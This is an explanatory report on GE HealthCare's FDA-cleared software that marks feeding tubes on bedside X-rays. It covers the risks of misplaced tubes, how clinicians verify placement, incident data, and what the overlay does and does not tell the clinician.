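# GE HealthCare's FDA-cleared software for detecting feeding tubes on bedside X-rays

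## Feeding tubes, bedside X-rays and what the FDA cleared

Critical Care Suite 3.0 is software that finds a feeding tube on an X-ray of the chest or abdomen. Its maker, the medical imaging company GE HealthCare, announced on 17 November 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared it for use in adults and children. The software runs on the mobile X-ray machine without an internet connection. It draws a coloured overlay on a copy of the image, marking the tube's path, tip and side port (an opening in the wall of some tubes, some way before the end). The overlay also marks the diaphragm and the airways around the carina, where the windpipe divides into the left and right main bronchi. The clinician, not the software, judges whether the tube is in a safe place.

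The FDA cleared the software seven months before GE HealthCare announced the clearance in November. According to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) entry, the agency received the application, number K253502, on 30 October 2025 and decided on 14 April 2026. A 510(k) clearance is the FDA's permission to market a device because it is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. In its letter of 14 April, the FDA (2026) told GE HealthCare that it could now market the software, so nothing changed in law in November. The company's release, as Targeted News Service carried it, accurately says that GE HealthCare "has received" clearance, but the trade headlines could easily give readers the impression that the FDA cleared the software in November.

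The FDA's documents list the device as "Critical Care Suite with Enteric Tube Positioning AI Algorithm", without a version number, so matching them to the announcement requires other sources. *GE HealthCare Lands FDA Clearance for On-Device Feeding Tube AI* (2026), a news item from the recruitment firm Zenopa, gives K253502 as the submission behind the November news. Murphy (2026), in *FDA clears GE HealthCare's imaging-AI feeding tube detection software*, reported a sensitivity of 99.2% for detecting the tube, the same value as in the FDA's file. Sensitivity is the share of images with a feature in which the software finds it. Specificity is the share of images without the feature in which the software correctly reports none. Calculating either requires a ground truth, meaning a set of expert markings to score the output against.

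K253502 covers one part of a larger GE HealthCare software suite, which already included algorithms that measure the position of a breathing tube and detect a collapsed lung. The new part, the enteric tube algorithm, is a neural network, a program with many internal numbers that its developers adjust using example images until its output is close to the right answers.

### Enteric tubes and the patients who need them

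An enteric tube is a feeding tube that staff pass through the nose or mouth into the stomach or small bowel. The most common kind, the nasogastric tube, runs from the nose to the stomach. A nasojejunal tube also enters through the nose but continues through the stomach to the jejunum, the middle section of the small bowel. According to *Application of visual placement of a nasojejunal indwelling feeding tube*, the main reasons for choosing a nasojejunal tube are a stomach that does not empty properly and a high risk of aspiration, which means breathing stomach contents into the lungs.

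Most patients in intensive care have the shorter kind, though practice varies. *Blind bedside postpyloric placement of spiral tube as rescue therapy* cites a seven-year worldwide survey in which only 5.5% of intensive care patients had a nasojejunal tube, and attributes this partly to the difficulty of getting a tube past the stomach's outlet. Feeding beyond the stomach was more common in *Nutrition support practices in critically ill head-injured patients*. Of the 926 tube-fed patients with a recorded tube position, 67% received feed only into the stomach, 11% only beyond it, and 22% by both routes at different times. Software that has to follow a tube to its end must therefore handle ends in quite different parts of the abdomen.

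These tubes are for patients who cannot safely eat or swallow, and for some who have just had gut surgery. According to *Guidelines for Verification of Gastric Tube Location in Adult Hospitalised Patients*, staff insert them in emergency rooms, intensive care units and surgical wards, usually at the bedside, and in critical care a nurse regularly does it. For children in intensive care, *Nutrition in Pediatric Intensive Care* lists disturbed consciousness, deep sedation and an inability to swallow or drink as reasons to use a tube. Staff also use nasogastric tubes to give drugs and to drain a blocked stomach, so the name "feeding tube" is slightly narrow.

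*Electromagnetic Sensor-Guided Enteral Access Systems* traces the first reported attempts at tube feeding to John Hunter in 1769, and says the technique remained uncommon until Dobbie and Hoffmeister reported good results with thin, weighted tubes in 1976.

Nobody seems to have a firm count of how many tubes hospitals place. *Nasogastric tube insertion length measurement and tip verification in adults* gives about 10 million nasogastric tubes a year in Europe and 1.2 million in the United States. *Complicated placement of a nasogastric tube in the gastric mucosa* gives the same American figure and more than 1 million for the United Kingdom. That is roughly 13 tubes a year per 1,000 people in Europe, about 15 in the United Kingdom and fewer than 4 in the United States. American hospitals are unlikely to use so many fewer tubes, so either the American count is too low or the three counts measure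 different things.

GE HealthCare's announcement, published in Imaging Technology News as *FDA Clears GE HealthCare's Critical Care Suite 3.0 Software* (2026), includes an estimate that 80% of intensive care patients receive nutrition through nasogastric or nasoenteric tubes. The company attributes the estimate to "research" but doesn't name a source. Zenopa repeats the number as fact, without mentioning research.

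Published counts put it in some perspective, because the answer depends heavily on which patients one counts and when:

| Patients | Share receiving feed into the gut | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Elderly, within 24 hours of admission to intensive care | 34.2% | *The mode and timing of administrating nutritional treatment* |
| Elderly, after 48 hours | 51.0% | same |
| Elderly, after day 7 | 63.7% | same |
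| Head-injured, at any point in the study | 94% | *Nutrition support practices in critically ill head-injured patients* |

The data on elderly patients come from *The mode and timing of administrating nutritional treatment*, a multicentre study. Its patient counts and percentages do not quite fit a single denominator, so the decimals mean little, but the share clearly rises with each day a patient stays. Eighty per cent falls between the figures for the two groups. It is plausible for patients who stay a while and are too ill to eat, but much too high for elderly patients on their first day.

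The 80% figure could also come from using the wrong denominator. In the study of elderly patients, 85% of those who received feed into the gut were fed into the stomach. Someone could easily miscopy a number like that, turning the share of *tube-fed* patients with a certain kind of tube into a share of *all* patients, but this is a guess. Either way, it is safe to say that a large share of intensive care patients have an enteric tube at some point, and that the 80% figure is GE HealthCare's.

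### Blind placement and what goes wrong

The person placing a nasogastric tube usually cannot see where it is going. They first estimate how much tube the patient needs, then slide it through a nostril, down the throat and oesophagus, and into the stomach. The main hazard is at the throat, where the tube can enter the windpipe, which opens just in front of the oesophagus.

An alert patient will usually cough or struggle if the tube goes the wrong way, and the person placing it will pull it back. Sedated and comatose patients don't give this warning. *Complicated placement of a nasogastric tube in the gastric mucosa* gives this as one reason the risk is high in intensive care, along with the breathing tubes that many patients there already have in the throat. Zand, Sabetian and Ghodrati (2011), in *Routine Change of Nasogastric Tube in Intensive Care Unit*, also describe placement in the lower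 airway as more likely in patients who are barely responsive or have a breathing tube.

If a feeding tube is in the airway and staff start the feed, the formula runs into the lung. If they keep pushing the tube, it can pierce the lung and let air into the space around it, and the lung collapses (a pneumothorax).

Zand and colleagues report the case of a 38-year-old man with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can paralyse the breathing muscles. He already had a breathing tube when staff routinely changed his nasogastric tube. The new tube went into his airway, feed flooded his bronchi, and he nearly died. Zand and colleagues concluded that a routine change is as dangerous as a first placement, and that continuous feeding may delay staff from noticing a misplaced tube.

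Inserting a tube to the wrong length is a less dramatic error. A tube that stops short releases feed into the oesophagus, and the feed can come back up and enter the lungs. A tube that goes in too far can coil in the stomach, turn back up into the oesophagus or pass into the duodenum, the first part of the small bowel. According to *Nasogastric tube insertion length measurement and tip verification in adults*, a tube in the duodenum can cause dumping syndrome, a reaction to food reaching the bowel too fast, in patients fed in large single doses. A tube can also coil in the oesophagus and never reach the stomach.

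It is hard to establish how often feeding tubes are misplaced or cause harm. Zand and colleagues call placement in the airway uncommon, while *Electromagnetic Sensor-Guided Enteral Access Systems* calls misplacement of conventional tubes relatively common. Both can be right, since misplacement includes every wrong position, of which the airway is the worst. *Guidelines for Verification of Gastric Tube Location in Adult Hospitalised Patients* cites a review of case reports for the view that adverse events are common. There is some reason to doubt this, because case reports describe patients who were harmed and leave out the thousands of tubes placed without trouble. They are useful for learning how tubes injure people but provide little evidence of how often it happens.

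*Complicated placement of a nasogastric tube in the gastric mucosa* cites a study in which staff in an intensive care unit inserted 740 feeding tubes. Fourteen (1.9%) went into the windpipe or lungs. Two patients died of complications that the researchers attributed directly to tube placement, or about one death for every 370 tubes.

The first of those rates is reasonably reliable for that unit, since 14 in 740 is statistically compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 3%. The death rate is much less certain. Two deaths could reflect a true risk well below one in 1,000 or close to one in 100. The study counted tubes in intensive care, where patients are least able to protest, so its rates should be higher than those for an awake patient on a surgical ward. The 14 also exclude tubes that coiled in the oesophagus or stopped short, so the total for all wrong positions is probably a good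 deal higher.

The same review puts American deaths from incorrect placement at roughly 1,200 to 3,600 a year. Those numbers are exactly 0.1% and 0.3% of 1.2 million, the review's figure for tubes placed in the United States each year, so someone probably multiplied a death rate by the number of placements instead of counting deaths. If so, an error in either input would carry over to the estimate. It would be too low if the true number of placements is several times higher, as the European and British figures hint, and too high if the death rate came from intensive care but was applied to all patients. The order of magnitude may be right, but the range isn't reliable enough to quote as a measurement.

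### Why the X-ray machine comes to the bed

Because placement is blind, someone has to check the tube's position before feeding starts, and *The Feasibility Study of a Revised Standard Care Procedure* calls X-ray the current gold standard for this check. The patient is often on a ventilator, with drips and monitors attached. Moving them to the radiology department takes several staff and carries risks, so a radiographer wheels an X-ray machine to the bed.

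In its summary for the FDA, GE HealthCare states that staff take images for enteric tube placement "almost exclusively" on mobile systems because the patients cannot easily move. The company says it therefore put the algorithm on its AMX Navigate mobile machine first. Carilion Clinic, which bought the machine, writes in *Carilion Giles Community Hospital Installs GE's Portable AMX Navigate Digital X-Ray System* that critical care patients benefit because staff no longer need to move them to radiology. There is little reason to doubt the two sources on this point, although neither the vendor nor its customer is neutral.

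According to the November announcement, as printed in Imaging Technology News, emergency departments account for 75% of "mobile X-ray system usage" and intensive care units for 51%. These figures add up to 126%, so they cannot be shares of one total.

Zenopa avoided having two shares that add up to more than 100% by writing that mobile X-ray accounts for 75% of imaging in emergency departments and 51% of imaging in intensive care. GE HealthCare's text does not say this, and it is unlikely. Many emergency patients can walk or ride to a fixed X-ray room or a CT scanner, while most intensive care patients cannot, so the mobile share would probably be higher in intensive care. A more natural explanation is that the figures come from a survey that let people choose more than one answer. In that case, 75% of respondents use mobile machines in the emergency department, 51% use them in intensive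 care, and many do both. The announcement's wording does not settle which reading is right, though under either one hospitals use mobile X-ray in both places.

After the exposure, the image goes to the hospital's image archive, the PACS (picture archiving and communication system), where radiologists open and report X-rays. The radiologist may be in another building with a queue of other studies, while the nurse or doctor who passed the tube is waiting at the bedside to start the feed. According to GE HealthCare's summary for the FDA, the markings appear on the X-ray machine immediately after the image is taken, for staff trained in placing or assessing enteric tubes, and reach the radiologist once the images arrive in the PACS. The bedside staff therefore see the tube marked before a radiologist has reported the image, but they still have to decide whether it is in the right place.

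## How clinicians check where a feeding tube has gone

An X-ray shows a feeding tube as a pale line but does not show the oesophagus, so the reader has to work out where the tube is from structures that do show up. Since 2011, British patient-safety guidance has taught staff to do this with four questions, which they answer before anyone starts the feed. Adapted from Radiopaedia's *Nasogastric tube positioning*, an article in an online radiology reference, they are:

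1. Does the tube follow the path of the oesophagus and avoid the curves of the bronchi?
2. Does it clearly bisect the carina?
3. Does it cross the diaphragm in the midline?
4. Is the tip clearly visible below the left side of the diaphragm?

If any answer is no, or the reader can't tell, nobody should use the tube yet.

Clinicians check the tube's path and its position at the carina because the windpipe and the oesophagus run close together. According to Radiology Masterclass' teaching page *Chest X-ray*, the oesophagus lies behind the windpipe and slightly to its left, then continues down the midline to the stomach. Seen from the front, a tube in either one looks much the same until it reaches the carina. There, a tube in the oesophagus continues straight down behind the fork and bisects the angle between the bronchi, while a tube in the airway has to turn left or right.

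A feeding tube that enters the airway more often goes into the right main bronchus than the left. *Radiological Confirmation of Enteral Feeding Tube Placement Before Initiating Enteral Nutrition* (Chhetri, Suthar and Parekh, 2026) attributes this to the right bronchus being wider and more vertical. The steeper angle presumably also makes the mistake harder to see, because the tube bends less.

The oesophagus passes through the diaphragm near the midline, whereas the bronchi spread outwards as they descend, so a tube in the lung is usually well off to one side by that level. The stomach lies mostly on the left, below the diaphragm. Radiology Masterclass advises that the tip should be at least 10 cm beyond the junction of the oesophagus and stomach. This check suits a nasogastric tube, but for a nasojejunal tube the reader has to compare the tip's position with its intended destination.

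The landmarks in Critical Care Suite's overlay can help with these questions, but the clinician still has to answer them.

### Why the tip alone is not enough

X-ray readers without formal training may look only at the tube's tip, according to American Nurse, a nursing journal. Patient Safety Learning's *Nasogastric tube (NGT) placement checks before first use in critical care settings* (2020) describes this as a potentially fatal mistake.

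The diaphragm is a dome, and the lungs reach further down behind it than in front. A frontal X-ray flattens this into one plane, and the visible edge of the diaphragm is the top of the dome. The tip of a feeding tube deep in the back of a lung can therefore appear to be below the diaphragm. Radiopaedia's *Enthusiastic NG insertion (RLL)* shows this in an 85-year-old woman who had had a stroke. Her tube was in the lower lobe of her right lung, but its tip appeared to be below the diaphragm.

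Radiopaedia's *Endobronchial nasogastric tube* describes a more worrying case, in an 80-year-old woman. Her tube also seemed to bisect the carina, and its tip lay well below the diaphragm, but it had followed a bronchus almost to the bottom of the right lung. The misplacement was recognizable because the tube crossed the diaphragm away from the midline.

A tube whose tip appears on the left can still be in the lung. Medical Protection's *Nasogastric tube errors* (2017), an article from an organisation that defends doctors in legal cases, includes an X-ray with the tip apparently below the left side of the diaphragm. The tube had followed the left bronchus into the left lung. Conversely, a correctly placed tube can look as if it ends in the lung if part of the stomach has slid up into the chest (a hiatus hernia).

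The four questions don't cover the side port. *Reporting Nasogastric Tube 'in the Stomach' Is Not Enough* (Schueremans and Hustings, 2025) describes a 67-year-old woman in intensive care whose tube ended just inside the stomach. A CT scan showed signs of aspiration in her right lung. When a tube ends there, the openings further back can still be in the oesophagus. Stomach contents can then enter an opening near the tip, run up inside the tube past the muscle that normally keeps them in the stomach, and leave through a higher opening, from which they can reach the airways. One case cannot prove that the tube caused the aspiration, particularly in a patient under general anaesthesia who had previously had a gastric bypass, but the mechanism is plausible. When the side port is level with the junction between the oesophagus and stomach, Chhetri and colleagues advise staff to withhold feed until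 they have advanced the tube by at least 5 cm.

### How readings go wrong

Some errors occur because the image is unsuitable. An ordinary chest X-ray may stop too high to show the tube's tip, in which case Radiology Masterclass suggests taking a second image. Under the standard in the Royal College of Radiologists' *Chest x-ray confirmation of nasogastric tube placement*, the radiographer avoids this by centring the beam lower than usual and adjusting the exposure so that the tube is visible to the bottom of the image. Radiographers can do this only if the request includes the reason for the X-ray.

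X-rays of intensive care patients also show other lines, including heart-monitor leads, drains and catheters. Fluid or infection makes the lungs look paler on the X-ray, so the tube stands out less. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Patient Safety Learning warned that the disease would make these X-rays harder to read because it makes the lungs look hazy.

*Placement of nasogastric tubes*, a report by England's health safety investigators (HSSIB), gives the most detailed account of a misreading. In December 2018, a 26-year-old cyclist in critical care with a head injury pulled out his feeding tube, and a senior nurse inserted a new one. The fluid she drew up tested as acidic, with a pH of 3.0, so feeding resumed, but the tube was in his left lung.

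His oxygen needs rose overnight, and staff took a chest X-ray at 12:12 the next day. The doctor who read it saw a cloudy left lung and diagnosed pneumonia, missing the tube that ran down the left bronchus. Another doctor read a second X-ray that night, looked mainly at the right side for a collapsed lung, and missed the tube too. A consultant later spotted the tube on the second image. By then about 1,450 ml of feed had gone into the patient's lungs. He survived and went home in January.

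Neither doctor was checking the tube. They didn't know that a colleague had replaced it, and both felt rushed. HSSIB attributes the misses to "inattentional blindness", the failure to see something in plain view while looking for something else. The investigators also found that an image took about 32 seconds to load on one of the unit's desktop computers. That small delay adds to the pressure on a doctor who has another patient to see.

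Both doctors had completed the hospital's training on reading these X-rays, so the case doesn't fit well with the usual remedy of more training. Training is clearly lacking elsewhere. HSSIB cites an evaluation that one NHS trust (a hospital organisation) began in 2016, in which 90% of the doctors and advanced nurse practitioners who confirmed tube positions by X-ray had received no specific training. According to Medical Protection, an audit of 166 junior doctors at five hospital sites found that fewer than a third had formal training in reading these X-rays. But HSSIB suspects that past reviews overemphasised training because hospitals investigating their own incidents rarely looked much beyond staff errors.

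### What incident reviews found

The NHS classes feeding, flushing or giving drugs through an undetected tube in the airway as a "never event", a serious incident that existing safeguards should prevent. *A Position Paper on Nasogastric Tube Safety* (Jones, 2020), written for the British nutrition society BAPEN, reproduces the most useful early breakdown of causes. A July 2016 alert in NHS Improvement's *Patient Safety Alert Stage 2 NG tube resource set* (2019) covers the following years. The latest counts come from two provisional NHS England releases (both 2026), one for the year to March 2026 and the other for the next three months.

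American Nurse (2018) reported an analysis of tube misplacements in the United States from 2011 to 2016. The analysis is not directly comparable with the British counts because it included tubes that staff found in time and tubes in the wrong part of the gut.

| Period and country | Reported incidents | Misread X-rays | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 to March 2010, UK | 100, including 21 deaths | 45, including 12 deaths | Jones |
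| September 2011 to March 2016, England | 95; 32 patients later died | Most common error; no count given | NHS Improvement |
| April 2025 to March 2026, England | 16 | 8 | NHS England |
| April to June 2026, England | 3 | 2 | NHS England |
| January 2011 to December 2016, US | 166 | 16 of 81 X-rays | American Nurse |

Misread X-rays account for about half of the British incidents wherever they have been counted. *Nasogastric tube insertion length measurement and tip verification in adults* gives a higher share for 2005 to 2010, 59% of non-fatal complications, but this seems to be a mistake because it divides all 45 misreadings by 76 non-fatal cases, although 12 of the 45 patients died. The breakdown in Jones implies 33 of 79 non-fatal cases, or 42%.

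NHS Improvement cautions that many of the 32 patients who died after 2011 were already critically ill, so the tube did not necessarily kill them. In the 2025–26 data, NHS England describes the eight misreadings as cases with "no indication" that staff had used the four questions. Staff may have used them without any record of it, but the description fits what earlier reviews found.

Never events of this kind in England fell from 40 in 2015–16 to 29 in 2018–19 and 16 in 2025–26. The fall looks too large to be chance, but the latest figure is provisional, and hospitals have been moving to a new reporting system. These events are also rare. NHS Improvement compared its 95 incidents with more than 3 million tubes, a rate of about one in 32,000. Jones objects that many of those tubes were for draining stomachs and, scaling down an American estimate, puts the rate at about one in 10,000. That is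 probably too high, since purchasing data in HSSIB's report show that about 607,000 tubes a year were sold specifically for feeding, three times the number Jones assumed.

American Nurse's *Reducing nasogastric tube misplacement* gives a rough idea of how often staff miss a misplaced tube, reporting that they misread 16 of 81 American X-rays (20%). These X-rays came only from reported cases in which the tube had gone wrong, so the figure does not apply to feeding-tube X-rays in general. Nobody can calculate the overall rate, because the United States has no mandatory central register of such cases.

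X-rays are the most accurate check and also the leading source of serious errors. One reason is that British hospitals are supposed to X-ray the patients in whom the simpler test has failed, and misplaced tubes will be more common in this group. Counts of incidents therefore can't show that X-rays are less reliable than the alternatives.

### Other checks

The main alternative is to draw fluid up the tube with a syringe and test its acidity on a paper strip. British guidance treats a pH between 1 and 5.5 as safe. The other methods detect quite different things:

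| Check | What it detects | Where it fails | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| pH of fluid from the tube | Acid at the tip | No fluid, acid-suppressing drugs, or stomach acid already in the oesophagus or lungs | Jones, HSSIB |
| Exhaled carbon dioxide | A tube in the airway | Doesn't establish that the tube has reached the stomach | American Nurse |
| Electromagnetic guidance | The path of the guidewire during insertion | Staff can misread the trace | Jones |
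| Camera in the tube | Anatomical landmarks along the way | Needs some skill in endoscopy | Jones |
| Ultrasound | The tube in the oesophagus or stomach | Obesity, gas in the bowel, tubes that go beyond the stomach, inexperienced operators | Chhetri and colleagues |

The pH test detects acid but doesn't show where the acid is. If a sedated patient has breathed in stomach contents, a tube in the lung can draw up acidic fluid. In a small BAPEN survey that Jones reports, six of 16 never events involved an apparently safe pH and a tube in the lung, and three of those six patients died. Some of these readings could also have been wrong. HSSIB found that manufacturers use different colour scales, so a nurse who compares a strip with the wrong box can misread it. The cyclist's nurses were also working in poor light.

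The test also often fails to confirm a tube that is in the right place. HSSIB cites a study in which pH identified 65.7% of stomach samples, compared with 97.2% for an experimental test for a stomach enzyme. After each failure, the patient has an X-ray that shows the tube is correctly placed. Lowering the pH limit might catch more tubes in the oesophagus, where Jones says readings between 4 and 5.5 are common, but it would lead to even more X-rays.

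Electromagnetic guidance follows a signal from the tube's guidewire. According to *Cortrak feeding tube placement*, which covers the most widely used system, the trace for a tube entering the stomach runs down the midline and turns left near the bottom of the breastbone. This resembles the path a reader looks for on an X-ray, and people can misjudge it in the same way. England's health service issued a warning in 2013 after two incidents in which staff relied on such a device instead of pH testing or X-ray and delivered feed into patients' lungs. Jones notes that expert teams using the technique have almost eliminated placement in the lung, so the operator's skill probably matters as much as the equipment.

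Some staff still use an old method despite the evidence against it. They push air down the tube and listen over the stomach for a "whoosh", but the lungs can produce a similar sound. In 2005, Britain's patient-safety agency told hospitals to stop using this method. American Nurse (2021) cites a survey of 408 critical care nurses in which 76% still used it, against the advice of their own professional bodies.

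### Which check comes first

In Britain, staff are supposed to test the pH of fluid from the tube before turning to X-ray. HSSIB quotes NHS guidance that hospitals should not X-ray every patient routinely, but only those from whom staff can't get fluid with a safe pH or who have some other specific need. Hospitals have not always followed this order. Before one English project to change staff behaviour, staff used X-ray as the first check 74.4% of the time and pH 11.6% of the time. Afterwards, they used X-ray first 8.9% of the time and pH 71.1%.

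*Initial and Ongoing Verification of Feeding Tube Placement in Adults* (2016) is a practice alert from the American Association of Critical-Care Nurses (AACN). It calls for at least two bedside checks during insertion, such as pH and carbon dioxide tests, and then an X-ray before the tube is first used, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AACN issues directives for feeding tube insertion, aspiration prevention*. The bedside checks help to predict where the tube is but don't replace the X-ray.

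American opinion varies, however. American Nurse (2021) urges nurses to adopt pH testing and calls it suitable for all patients, which is hard to reconcile with the test's failures in people who take acid-suppressing drugs. Chhetri and colleagues accept pH testing as a first check for suitable patients in one passage, but elsewhere describe X-ray as the first-line method that major guidelines recommend.

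The two countries' practices differ less in intensive care than their general rules suggest. Jones advises a specially requested X-ray for patients with reduced consciousness, because a safe pH reading may come from acid they have already inhaled. In the cyclist's case, British staff followed the pH rule as written and delivered feed into a lung. An X-ray before the first feed might have prevented this if the person reading it was looking for the tube.

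### Children

A child's smaller body leaves less room for error in how far the tube goes in. The adult target of 10 cm beyond the junction cannot be used for a newborn, whose whole stomach is shorter than that. But a newborn's chest and abdomen fit in a single image, known as a "babygram". The tip is then less likely to be outside the frame, though more of the body is exposed to radiation.

Repeated radiation is a stronger objection to X-ray checks in children than in adults. Jones notes that children need replacement tubes more often, usually because the tube has come out, and the radiation from an X-ray after every replacement would accumulate. The reader may also be unable to follow the tube at all if it isn't radiopaque, meaning visible on X-ray. HSSIB states that all nasogastric tubes are radiopaque, but NHS Improvement found that some hospitals had trouble maintaining supplies of radiopaque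 tubes.

American guidance for children is much closer to the British approach. In 2012 a US child-safety organisation called for an end to the listening test and recommended pH testing as the method with the best evidence. Medical Xpress' *New best practices recommended for feeding tube location verification in pediatric patients* (2018) summarises later recommendations that reserve X-rays for difficult placements, children at high risk of misplacement, and any child who deteriorates soon afterwards. ASPEN's *Pediatric Nasogastric Tube Placement and Verification* (2019), a pocket card from the American nutrition society, lists critically ill children and those with a weak gag reflex among the patients who need an X-ray. Many children in intensive care will therefore have one anyway. The card also recommends that the X-ray report cover the tube's path and tip and confirm that the tube is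 fit to use.

Other methods have particular limits in children. According to American Nurse, electromagnetic guidance works only in children big enough for a size 8 French tube, which is about 2.7 mm across. Milk raises stomach pH, so Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust tells staff to wait 15 to 30 minutes after stopping a newborn's continuous feed before testing it. ASPEN's *NOVEL News Issue 12* (2026) reports that nearly every newborn intensive care unit uses feeding tubes, but there is little high-quality research on how to check their placement in newborns.

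### Waiting for a reading

Good measurements of the time between a bedside X-ray and a radiologist's report seem to be lacking. *Nasogastric tube insertion length measurement and tip verification in adults* cites delays of up to 8 or 9 hours per tube placement in giving feed, fluids and drugs, and a loss of 18.8% of feeding time. Both figures cover the whole X-ray confirmation process, including the wait for the machine.

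In some units, the formal report never comes. Staff told HSSIB that it was not uncommon for critical care doctors to read their own X-rays without a radiologist, as happened with the cyclist. His doctors looked at the two images 46 and 51 minutes after the exposures, well within the hospital's two-hour limit for tube checks. Yet the feed ran for almost 16 hours after the first X-ray showed the tube in his lung. At the rate nurses recorded that morning, about half of the 1,450 ml went in during those hours. A faster first look would not have helped him much, but a formal report that mentioned the tube might have.

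A radiology report can also come too late to help. Medical Protection describes a case in which a doctor glanced at a 70-year-old man's X-ray without having been told that it was meant to check his feeding tube. She told the nurses that it "looked ok" and wrote nothing down. Radiology did not phone to say that the tube was misplaced until after the weekend. By then a nurse had already drawn feed out of the man's breathing tube, and he died two days later.

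The Royal College of Radiologists' *NG Tubes pathway* (2026) is meant to shorten the wait while still having a trained person read the X-ray. A radiographer with specific training goes through the four questions when taking the X-ray and records the result. If the tube passes, the ward can start feeding. If it doesn't, or the image is unclear, the radiographer alerts someone immediately. *Immediate chest radiograph interpretation by radiographers improves patient safety* describes a similar scheme for children, in which radiographers already trained to check adults' X-rays take a one-hour course and must then get all ten test images right.

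## What the software shows at the bedside and what it leaves to the clinician

Under the Royal College of Radiologists' scheme, the radiographer who takes the X-ray also reads it while the machine is still at the bedside. GE HealthCare's software marks the X-ray at the same point, but its markings are not an interpretation of the image.

### From exposure to archive

The radiographer takes a frontal X-ray of the chest or abdomen, and a computer inside the AMX Navigate analyses it. If the software finds a tube, a copy of the X-ray appears on the machine's screen with the overlay. In its summary for the FDA, GE HealthCare says the software marks the tube first, then the airways and diaphragm, which suggests that these landmarks appear only when the software finds a tube.

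The machine sends the annotated copy to the PACS as a separate image, so the original stays unmarked. It also sends a data tag that records whether the software found an enteric tube. The tag is one of the labelled fields stored with each image in DICOM, the standard format for medical images.

Hospitals can show the tagged result of the suite's breathing-tube algorithm in the radiologist's worklist, according to GE HealthCare's product page *Critical Care Suite on-device AI*. If they can do the same with the new feeding-tube tag, a radiologist will know before opening an X-ray that it shows a feeding tube. But the tag is the same whether the tube is in the stomach or the lung, so hospitals can't use it to move the dangerous cases up the queue.

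The FDA's indications name two groups of users: radiologists, and licensed health professionals trained to place enteric tubes or assess their placement independently. A radiographer without that training can take the X-ray and will see the overlay, but isn't an intended user. A nurse trained to place tubes is an intended user, even without any training in reading X-rays. Few of the English staff who confirmed tube positions had been specifically trained to do so, so some of the first people to see the overlay will probably be among the least practised at reading X-rays.

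The indications also rule out using the software in place of a qualified professional's review of the image or as the sole basis for a diagnosis. Murphy adds that the software is not meant to replace a hospital's established procedures for confirming placement. A ward that requires a pH test or a radiologist's report before feeding still needs one.

### Five markings and four questions

The software's five markings are the tube, tip, side port (if present), diaphragm and airways. Each of the four reading questions needs at least two of these, plus something the software does not supply:

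| Reading question | Markings that help | What the clinician still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tube follow the oesophagus and avoid the bronchi? | Tube, airways | Where the oesophagus runs, since neither the X-ray nor the overlay shows it |
| Does it bisect the carina? | Tube, airways | Whether the tube continues between the bronchi or bends into one |
| Does it cross the diaphragm in the midline? | Tube, diaphragm | Where the midline is, and whether the patient is lying twisted |
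| Is the tip visible below the left side of the diaphragm? | Tip, diaphragm | Whether the marked point is really the end of the tube, and whether it is in the stomach |

The overlay probably helps most at the carina, which can be hard to pick out on a bedside X-ray. The software colours the carina and both bronchi, so the reader can quickly see whether the tube goes between them. The reader has to judge the midline from the spine, which the software doesn't mark.

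The diaphragm marking needs more careful reading because the lungs reach well below the visible edge at the back, so a tube tip that appears below that edge may still be in a lung. Colouring the edge makes it easier to see, but a coloured tip below a coloured diaphragm could look more reassuring than the same tube on a plain image.

The side port marking goes beyond the four questions. To use it, the clinician needs to know whether the port has passed the junction of the oesophagus and stomach. The software doesn't mark this junction, but the junction is normally close to where the tube crosses the diaphragm, so the clinician can judge roughly from the distance between that crossing and the port. This estimate could be wrong in a patient with a hiatus hernia.

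If the overlay doesn't mark a side port, the tube may not have one, or the software may have missed it. If there is no overlay, a tube may still be present, and a reader who can see one on the plain image should trust the image.

### A tube in the right lung

Suppose a nurse passes a feeding tube in a sedated patient, and it goes down the windpipe and right main bronchus to the bottom of the right lung, behind the dome of the diaphragm. The radiographer takes an X-ray, and the software traces the tube correctly.

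The overlay should then show a line that runs down the middle of the chest to the carina and continues along the marked right bronchus, which appears on the left of the screen because radiologists view X-rays as if facing the patient. The line crosses the diaphragm several centimetres from the spine, and the tip marking is below the diaphragm.

All those markings are correct even though the tube is in the lung. GE HealthCare's summary for the FDA describes no on-screen warning for this case, and the tag in the PACS records only that the software found a tube. The clinician has to notice that the line follows one bronchus instead of passing between the two, that it crosses the diaphragm to one side, and that the tip is on the patient's right. A clinician who checks only the tip will see a marker below the diaphragm and may start the feed.

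Some misplaced tubes are harder to spot. In a Radiopaedia case, an 80-year-old patient's tube seemed to bisect the carina. An accurate overlay would have reproduced that appearance, and only the crossing at the diaphragm would have shown that the tube was misplaced.

The overlay might have helped the cyclist whose case HSSIB investigated more. His doctors knew how to read these X-rays but were looking for something else, and a coloured line down the left bronchus is hard to miss. GE HealthCare says the suite's algorithms analyse images automatically, so the line could appear even when nobody had asked about a tube. The doctors would still have had to look at the annotated copy and consider what the line meant.

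### No measurement and no verdict

GE HealthCare's summary for the FDA lists the five markings under "visualization" outputs and "None" under "quantification" outputs. The company does not describe any output that classifies a tube as correctly placed or misplaced.

Some descriptions of the product could give a different impression. In the same summary, GE HealthCare calls the algorithm "a quantification tool". The company used that phrase accurately for its breathing-tube algorithm in 2021 and probably reused it here. The November announcement, as Imaging Technology News printed it, refers to "tube assessment capabilities", which a hurried reader could take to mean that the software itself assesses the tube.

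The breathing-tube algorithm finds the tip of the tube and the carina and displays the vertical distance between them, according to the FDA file republished by the consultancy Innolitics as *Critical Care Suite with Endotracheal Tube Positing AI algorithm (K211161)*. The FDA cleared this algorithm only for adult-sized patients, whereas the enteric tube algorithm also covers children.

The software measures that distance on the image, not in the patient. X-rays spread out from their source, so anything in front of the detector appears enlarged. If the source is 100 cm from the detector and the tube is 10 cm in front of the detector, the enlargement is 100 ÷ 90, or about 1.11, and a real gap of 4 cm measures about 4.4 cm. The algorithm doesn't correct for this, or for a patient lying at an angle. GE HealthCare (2021) gives an average error of less than 1 mm, but this is presumably the difference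 between the software's measurements and experts' measurements of the same image, in which case it leaves out the enlargement.

The clinician still decides whether the distance is acceptable. The suite's collapsed-lung algorithm goes further, giving what GE HealthCare (2023) describes as an immediate notification that a collapsed lung is present or absent. The screen also displays a confidence level.

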